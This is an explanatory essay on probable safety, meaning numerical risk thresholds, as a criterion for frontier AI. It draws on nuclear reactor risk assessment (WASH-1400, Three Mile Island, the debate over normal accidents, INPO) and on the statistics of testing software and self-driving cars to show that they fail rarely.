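# Probable safety as a criterion for AI, and the objection that it oversimplifies irreducible risk

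## What it means to say that a system is probably safe

Probable safety is a criterion for deciding whether people may use a system that could do serious harm. A system passes if the probability that it causes such harm, over a stated period or number of uses, is below a stated limit. In United States aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these limits and discusses how companies and regulators could set similar ones for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

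The period or number of uses matters as much as the limit. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per use comes to about a thousand harmful events over a billion uses.

"Probable safety" is a convenient label, not an established technical term, and engineers and regulators use other terms for parts of the idea. A failure rate is how often a system fails per hour, per year or per use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may build or use the system. An analyst estimates failure rates, uses them to work out the residual risk and compares it with the threshold.

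People who work with such limits may call something safe even though it carries some danger. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of product standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context under society's current values. It adds that every product has some residual risk.

AI developers have mostly not adopted numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), they rely instead on capability thresholds. Once a model reaches a certain level of skill, at cyberattacks for example, the developer adds safeguards or holds back the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,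 Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Some proposals for safety cases, however, would require the developer to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold while the system is in use.

### The formula for risk

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula:

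R = Σᵢ fᵢ × cᵢ

Here *i* stands for one event on a list of everything that might go wrong, *fᵢ* is the number of times a year analysts expect it to happen, and *cᵢ* is the harm it does each time. The sign Σ means "add up over the whole list", and R is the total risk per year, in whatever unit the analyst uses for harm, such as deaths or euros.

Suppose a warehouse robot damages goods twice a year at a cost of €500 each time, and starts a €1 million fire once in fifty years. The damaged goods contribute €1,000 a year and the fire €20,000, so R is €21,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the fire, which most owners of the robot will never see.

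The same arithmetic applies to the misuse of AI. For each route by which an attacker might use a model, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. It then subtracts the harm that the same route would cause without AI, and adds up the differences across routes. If an attack has several stages, its probability of success is the product of each stage's probability of success given that the earlier stages worked, so small improvements at each stage compound. An attack with four stages that each succeed half the time works once in sixteen attempts; if AI help raises every stage to 70%, it works about once in four.

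### Two systems with the same expected loss

R is an average, also called the expected loss, so very different dangers can have the same R. For example, suppose system A has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, system B has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing a million people, and neither does any other harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident | 1 | 1,000,000 |
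| Chance of an accident per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | about 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one accident in a century | about 63% | about 1 in a million |

The standard deviation measures how far a year's result typically is from the average, and it is a thousand times larger for B than for A. B carries tail risk, the risk of very rare and very harmful outcomes. The "tail" is the thin far end of a graph of possible losses. After a century of use, A will probably have killed someone, but B almost certainly won't have.

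The estimate for A is also easier to test than the estimate for B. A hundred copies of A running for ten years should cause about ten deaths, enough to show whether the estimate is roughly right. The same trial of B would almost certainly cause no deaths, whether the true chance were 1 in 100 million or a hundred times that.

A limit on probability alone does not settle which system is safer, because the answer depends on which harm the limit covers. If no system may have more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing anyone, B passes and A fails. The results reverse if the limit is instead a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing a thousand people.

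Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk for this reason. They proposed that an analyst list scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and draw a curve showing the chance of losses greater than any given size. For A, the curve starts at 1 in 100 and drops to zero beyond one death. For B, it starts far lower and stays flat up to a million deaths. The curves cross, so neither system is simply riskier than the other.

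Someone who counts every death equally might still be content to rate A and B alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out the objection that such a rule forbids any extra caution about large disasters. Anyone following it must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, because the expected loss is half as large. An analyst can build some of this caution into the formula by giving large losses extra weight, or by using *cᵢ* to count further losses, such as the damage a million deaths at once would do to hospitals, supply lines and governments. Kaplan and Garrick allow for weighting of this kind but warn that reducing a curve to one number always loses a great deal of information.

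### Where the probability comes from

A figure such as "1 in 10,000 per year" can come from three very different sources. It may be an observed frequency, which is the number of failures divided by hours or uses. It may be calculated from a model, in which an analyst breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities, as engineers did for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Or it may be a person's degree of belief, like most published probabilities of human extinction from AI.

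Observed frequencies depend on what gets counted, though they look like the most reliable kind of evidence. Anterola and colleagues contrast two figures for the yearly cost of cybercrime. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. A worldwide estimate based on victim surveys and security spending is about $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit based only on reported losses would start from a number that is far too low. Frequencies also describe the past, and they apply to the future only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same.

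Unlike a count of past events, a calculation can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. But its result depends on every assumption about how the steps fit together. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, stresses dependence between failures. One flood or earthquake can disable several components that the analyst treated as independent, and the real chance of disaster is then much higher than the calculated one.

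Kaplan and Garrick give degrees of belief a definite meaning, which addresses the worry that they are too vague for a safety rule. They use a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Saying that something has probability 0.632 means being exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They also reject the complaint that nobody can use probability when data are scarce, because they argue that this is exactly the situation probability is for. That is a good defence of using probabilities, but it does not show that any particular number is right. Paté-Cornell, who favours numerical methods, warns that experts can be biased and that some are unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

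Most real estimates mix all three. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues based the total harm on outside surveys but chose illustrative values themselves for the attack volumes and success probabilities. They applied the same method to biological weapons but declined to give a number because they found the evidence too thin.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

An outcome can be uncertain because of chance or because of lack of knowledge. A fair die has a known probability of 1/6 for each face, but nobody can say how the next throw will land. If the die may be loaded and nobody has checked, the probabilities are also unknown. Specialists call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

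A single probability combines random variation in failures with uncertainty about the failure rate itself. Suppose a company owns 1,000 machines of an old type, and long records show that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. The company can plan for about one failure a year. Now suppose it buys 1,000 machines of a new type. Its engineers are 90% confident that the yearly failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but they see a 10% chance that a design flaw makes it 1 in 100. The average is again about 1 in 1,000. Yet the new fleet will have either almost no failures or about ten every year, and buying more machines will not remove this uncertainty, since all of them share the flaw if it exists. Kaplan and Garrick recommend reporting the spread of plausible failure rates along with the average.

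Further study can reduce this kind of doubt. If the new machines ran for 300 machine-years without a failure, the probability the engineers assign to a flaw should fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

That works only because the engineers could name the possible flaw and say how often it would cause a failure. Under deep uncertainty they cannot, because the possible outcomes are hard to list or nobody can justify probabilities for them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, put frontier AI in this category. They argue that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and experts on its catastrophic risks dispute both the scenarios and the numbers used in them. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports that Stirling (2007) went further, calling risk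 assessment without strong knowledge of outcomes and probabilities irrational and potentially misleading.

To account for missing scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line called "other" to the list and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This is better than leaving the line out, which amounts to setting its probability at zero. But for a new technology this evidence is weak, because a short record without disasters is compatible with a fairly high rate of them. The line also needs a figure for harm, and it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the damage from an event they cannot describe.

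### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Critics of probable safety often say that some risk is irreducible. This can mean that harm will still sometimes happen after every available safeguard is in place. It can also mean that some uncertainty will remain no matter how much more data is collected, such as uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die or about a question that only a forbidden experiment could answer.

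Risk and uncertainty can each persist without the other. A vaccine might continue to injure one person in a million, and doctors might know that rate precisely. A company might never find out how an AI system would behave with access to a power grid, but it could make that ignorance harmless by never giving the system that access.

Irreducible risk is also narrower than residual risk. A developer that has installed two of five available safeguards still has residual risk, some of which it could remove by installing the others. The irreducible part is what no available safeguard or further study would remove while the system stays in use. It can shrink over time, so ISO/IEC ask standard-writers to review tolerable levels of risk as technology and knowledge improve. A developer who calls a risk irreducible should therefore explain which safeguards it has tried.

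### The objections, and the case for a number

Critics make four main objections to probable safety. A single figure can make a rare catastrophe look equivalent to frequent small harms. The estimate covers only the failures that somebody thought to list. The theory or argument behind the probability may be wrong. The limit on acceptable risk reflects a value judgement about who should bear how much risk for whose benefit, and expressing it as a number can make that judgement look like a technical finding.

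Supporters of risk limits concede much of this last point. Koessler and colleagues observe that such limits rely on an ethical view that people rarely spell out, one concerned more with total harms and benefits than with individual rights. Kaplan and Garrick doubted that "acceptable risk" means anything by itself. They argued that no sensible person accepts a risk except in return for some benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

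The best argument for the criterion is that some risk has to be allowed, because zero risk is unattainable for any system that people use. A rule against imposing any risk of death on others would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, forbid driving a car through a town where other people live. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to allow, and refusing to state a number only makes that decision harder to see. Paté-Cornell objects to adjectives such as "small" because they mix facts with the speaker's preferences and give no way to compare dangers. An outsider can check a stated probability against incidents, compare it with a competitor's figure or dispute a particular step in the calculation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a similar case for measurable thresholds, but acknowledges that there is no wide agreement on when a risk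 becomes intolerable.

Kaplan and Garrick also replied to people who would reject a technology because its list of failures is incomplete. They argued that any alternative has unlisted failures too, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to choose one over the other. That is true, but one list may be less complete than the other, and an unfamiliar system that is changing quickly probably has more unlisted failures than one that has been used for decades.

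Whether to estimate a system's risk and how much weight to give the estimate are separate questions. A fixed limit can keep a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it sees the estimate, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds but consider current estimates for AI too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

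## Nuclear reactors: calculating the chance of a meltdown

A meltdown, or core melt, happens when the uranium fuel in a reactor overheats until it melts. This can happen even after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to give off heat that cooling systems must carry away. In the early 1970s about fifty commercial plants were running in the United States. None had melted its fuel, so nobody could measure how often this would happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, was the first full-scale attempt to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about sixty people on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million.

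Earlier estimates had differed by many orders of magnitude. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) reports that one contractor in the mid-1960s put the chance of a major accident as high as 1 in 500 per year of operation. A second estimate, based on a mixture of judgement and failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 quadrillion. Later, the manufacturer General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was below 1 in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, thought General Electric's figure was nonsense. When he met Rasmussen in 1972 to plan the new study, he wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how to do it.

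### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to find the steps of each accident and combine their probabilities. The method is now called probabilistic risk assessment.

An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and runs forward in time. It branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. To estimate how often that accident would happen, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability of each later branch, given what has already gone wrong.

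Many safety systems had never failed as a whole, so the team had no records from which to take those branch probabilities. An analyst can calculate them with a fault tree, starting from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and working backward through its possible causes, then the causes of those, to parts and human errors with known failure rates. If two valves sit side by side, both must stick shut to block the flow, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If they sit one after the other, either can block it, so the analyst can roughly add the probabilities.

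One path in the study begins with a power cut:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 times a year |
| The auxiliary pumps that help remove heat also fail | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 |
| Result: the core melts | 6 in a million per year |

About half the time, power would return soon enough to run the systems that trap radioactivity inside the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. That leaves a 3 in a million chance per year that it would not. The team estimated a 0.6 chance that the building would then burst under pressure, so this path would lead to a large release about twice in a million years.

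The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that the total probability of core damage is the sum of the probabilities of every path that leads to it. Rasmussen's team estimated about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors they expected by 1980. They thought the true probabilities could be five times higher or lower, or between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

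They then combined the releases with weather records and census data. Most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards, and only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people. For a hundred reactors, the chance of an accident killing a thousand or more people was 1 in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. These comparisons, which the team put at the front of the report, counted only deaths within about a year. In the worst accident they calculated, cancer would also kill about 1,500 people a year for several decades.

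### When one cause disables several safeguards

A simple calculation illustrates Paté-Cornell's warning about dependent failures. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if 5% of failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, a bad batch of bearings or a technician who makes the same mistake on both, then they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, some fifty times as often. A third pump would barely help if the same causes can disable it too.

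Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team allowed for many of the connections they could see. In the power-cut example, the auxiliary pumps fail almost four times as often as they would with grid power, partly because two reactors shared an emergency diesel generator that could serve only one at a time.

Connections that no diagram showed were harder to account for. For earthquakes, the team considered two safety systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being damaged by an earthquake of a given size. Both would fail in one in a million such earthquakes if the failures were independent, and in one in 1,000 if the systems always failed together. With no data to decide between these numbers, the team took their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. This came to about 3 in 100,000, and the team allowed for it being up to thirty times too high or too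 low.

Rasmussen's team used the same method for control rods, which stop the chain reaction, and it became the most disputed calculation in the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) worked through it in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods all fail about once in a trillion demands. If instead 1% of single-rod failures involve every rod, the chance is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

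They preferred an estimate based on experience. The shutdown system had failed during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), they calculated a failure rate four to five times higher than the study's.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After a year reviewing the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the physicist Harold Lewis and six colleagues could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often made the pessimistic assumptions that regulators favour, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. But they had probably underrated failures with a common cause and missed some accidents. The reviewers were sure only that the error range was "greatly understated". They wrote that a factor of five was too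 small but did not offer a replacement.

One reason was that the team had analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off that made a meltdown after a failed shutdown ten times less likely. Many of the other reactors had no such device.

Defenders of the study mostly disputed the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the central estimate was probably twelve times too high, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of thirteen. Lewis, interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, said he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty. Understating the uncertainty matters more for a safety limit than an error in a known direction, because nobody can correct for an error of unknown size and sign.

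The list of accidents was also open to doubt. The team had reasoned, without a calculation, that fires would add little to the risk. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cable insulation at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled several cooling systems at once. Using that fire as a guide, Rasmussen's team estimated that fires could cause a meltdown about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the rate from everything else, which they judged to be within their margin of error. Lewis and colleagues remained unconvinced that fires and earthquakes were negligible. The team left sabotage out of the total because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

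In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that its peer review had been inadequate. The commission admits in an official history that the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel made the valve appear closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept almost all of the radioactivity inside.

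The Three Mile Island accident hurt the industry but improved the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study. The Reactor Safety Study had found that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect those findings. Wellock credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident.

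The Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. The first is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Rasmussen's team had put the yearly risk of death from all accidents at about 1 in 1,600, so the limit is roughly 1 in 1.6 million per year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) also cites a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, which for a hundred reactors means one damaged core a century on average.

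The safety goals make probable safety a matter of policy, though the Commission treats them as aims for its rules and does not require each plant to prove that it meets them. Proof would be difficult because estimates of core damage frequency are so uncertain. NUREG-1150, the Commission's 1990 study of five plants, gave each frequency as a distribution. The top of the 90% range was ten to a hundred times the bottom, even with earthquakes and other external events left out. A plant with a central estimate of 1 in 20,000 could therefore meet the core damage limit on that estimate but exceed it at the top of the range.

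### Comparing the estimate with the record

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five reactors have suffered large core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years would have produced about one. The actual rate is about 1 in 4,000, at the very edge of the range estimated in 1975.

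If we count accidents instead of reactors, there have been three, or about 1 in 7,000, which is well inside the range. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be roughly 8%. The record is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors.

Five reactors melted in three accidents because the three at Fukushima failed from a common cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators and electrical equipment serving several reactors. If three reactors each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a year, all three would melt in the same year on average once every 8 trillion years. Rasmussen's team had called the risk from tidal waves negligible for American plants, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. Fukushima's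 designers had also allowed for waves, but the tsunami was much larger than they had planned for.

Specialists disagree about whether to pool all these reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building, so it is weak evidence about the American designs that Rasmussen's team studied. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compares Rasmussen's study with experience, pools American, worldwide and US Navy reactors and concludes that the study's core-melt estimate cannot be too low. Lewis and colleagues had doubted that naval experience applied to commercial plants. A pooled rate also hides differences between plants, and a few bad ones may account for most of the danger.

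Counting only American commercial reactors avoids some of these problems but leaves very little evidence, with one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. By the usual 95% standard, that record fits any true rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Excluding designs after they fail can also mislead, because anyone who does it every time will always find a clean record among the designs that remain. And because operators changed their plants after every major accident, even a well-measured historical rate may not describe the reactors running today.

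### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the problem went beyond poor estimates, because serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means one step follows another quickly, with little time to stop and think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university has only the first, since trouble in one department spreads slowly, and a dam has only the second, since it can fail fast but engineers understand how it works.

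Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A stuck valve, a misleading indicator and backup valves left closed were each minor faults, but together they produced a situation that trained operators misread for more than two hours. He argued that extra safeguards can make this worse, because every new device brings new interactions. He also thought managers faced a dilemma, because complex systems need people on the spot to use their own judgement while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and an organisation cannot easily have both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

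An accident can be "inevitable" and still be rare. A meltdown with a chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is also inevitable if enough reactors run for long enough, and Perrow's theory does not give a rate. His real disagreement is with the risk analysts' belief that they can list the combinations of failures that matter in an event tree. He believes the worst accidents come from combinations nobody would think to include.

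Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. The researchers found that these organisations managed to combine central control with local judgement. Routine work followed the chain of command, but in an emergency whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

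That is a good answer to Perrow's dilemma but weaker evidence about disasters, because the researchers chose organisations with good records, and a few decades without a catastrophe prove little about the chance of a rare one. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The official record looked excellent, but in the archives he found a long series of close calls and officials who had reasons to play them down. He judged that Perrow's theory fitted better. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised both schools and analyses accidents as failures of control.

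### Finding weak points

Many engineers would sooner give up the overall probability than the method used to calculate it. Lewis and colleagues criticized the study, but they called event and fault trees sound and wanted the regulator to use them more. They thought the study was more useful to regulators for identifying which accidents mattered most than for estimating how likely any of them was. Frank von Hippel, one of the group's seven members, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below what experience had already shown.

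In one of the two reactors, for example, two check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, separated the high-pressure cooling system from pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both valves failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment building, and radioactivity would have a direct route to the open air. If only one failed, nobody would notice. Rasmussen's team estimated that both would fail about 4 times in a million reactor-years. This accident made up a small share of all meltdowns but was the main source of risk for the largest releases. Testing each valve every month would make it about twenty times less likely. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

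The repair made sense whether the original figure was 4 in a million or 40 in a million. Ranking dangers is easier than measuring them, because an error that affects every path equally leaves the order unchanged. But a ranking can still be wrong if the analyst has left out a path or badly misjudged a common cause.

For that reason, regulators do not rely on the calculation alone. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines probabilities with engineering judgement. The Commission also requires defence in depth, the use of several different safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. Wellock recounts that in the late 1960s General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that plants could rely less on containment. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the regulator, answered that the lines of defence should differ in nature and purpose.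 The regulator refused to relax containment in exchange for better cooling, though it later softened its draft requirements.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported Beck's view. The emergency cooling worked, but the operators turned it down, and they could have turned down a second or third cooling system just as easily. The containment building worked without any action from them. Different safeguards can still share a weakness, as the flooding at Fukushima showed, but an engineer can see the value of having them without a trustworthy estimate of the overall risk.

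### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that one more accident anywhere would destroy public confidence in all of them. David Victor, a political scientist on INPO's advisory board, described its peer-review system in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Experts from different companies inspect one another's plants and share what they learn. The government still sets binding rules and imposes penalties. INPO was also the model for an international body that helps review almost every reactor in the world.

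Victor credits INPO with making plants both safer and more profitable, but the government tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years without INPO or the government's inspectors catching it.

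Victor proposes a similar body for AI, starting with the large developers working in the United States. Its reviewers would study new risks and help companies avoid the worst of them. Two heads of AI companies made related proposals in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind outlined a system of self-regulation based on parts of the financial industry. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for evaluators who would work inside AI companies and make sure the companies understood the risks. Victor thinks Amodei's version is not independent enough.

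The nuclear companies had some advantages that AI developers lack. Most were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. AI developers compete fiercely, and Victor expects them to resist lending out key employees or exposing trade secrets. He suggests that the new body hire its own engineers and pay them well. He points out that companies usually regulate themselves because they fear disaster or stricter government rules, and he doubts that the US government can still credibly threaten such rules. He thinks AI has probably not yet had an incident serious enough to lead to such a body.

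## Self-driving cars: proving a low crash rate by testing

Engineers had to calculate the chance of a meltdown because they had no meltdowns to count, but car crashes are common. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, states that crashes in the United States in 2013 caused 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries per 100 million miles. A developer can try to show that a self-driving car is safe enough by driving it a long way and comparing its record with these rates. The distance needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

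### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. A trial could be a mile of driving or an hour of flight. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

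(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 3,000 patients has a stroke, researchers can be 95% confident that the stroke rate is below 1 in 1,000.

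This means that if the rate were above 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size would have produced at least one stroke more than 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, so someone with good reason to distrust the drug before the trial may still distrust it afterwards.

Confirming the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft.

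### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993 two pairs of researchers asked whether there was a shortcut to proving a low failure rate for software, which by then was helping to fly airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli called systems "ultrareliable" if they fail less than once in 10 million hours. Their example was a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

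Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, and statistical models can use past fixes to predict how reliable a program has become. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, fitted one of these models to an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last of these bugs.

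*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software reliability improves much more slowly as testing and fixing continue. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain are hard to find, and removing them barely lowers the failure rate. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

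Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But as with reactor pumps, one cause can make several versions fail. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others and the versions tend to fail on the hard ones.

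Butler and Finelli added that no feasible experiment could rule this out. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly infer that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish ultrareliability for one version or for several.

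Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using degrees of belief. On their analysis, if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that it will last another *t* hours is therefore 50%. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a million more is about 1 in 1,000.

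An observer who starts with strong evidence from elsewhere can be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers had such evidence. If a development method has produced ten excellent programs out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be excellent. That is encouraging, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance is far greater than one in a billion.

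A team might write ultrareliable software, but nobody would know it was that reliable until people had used it for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest designing the software's surroundings so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

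### How many miles are enough

Human drivers kill someone about once in 90 million miles, which is a much easier target than aviation's. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three different claims:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
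| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It applies only if nobody dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

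The larger numbers arise because small counts vary by chance. If a fleet would average 100 deaths over some distance, the actual number will often be 90 or 110. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a developer needs to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in total.

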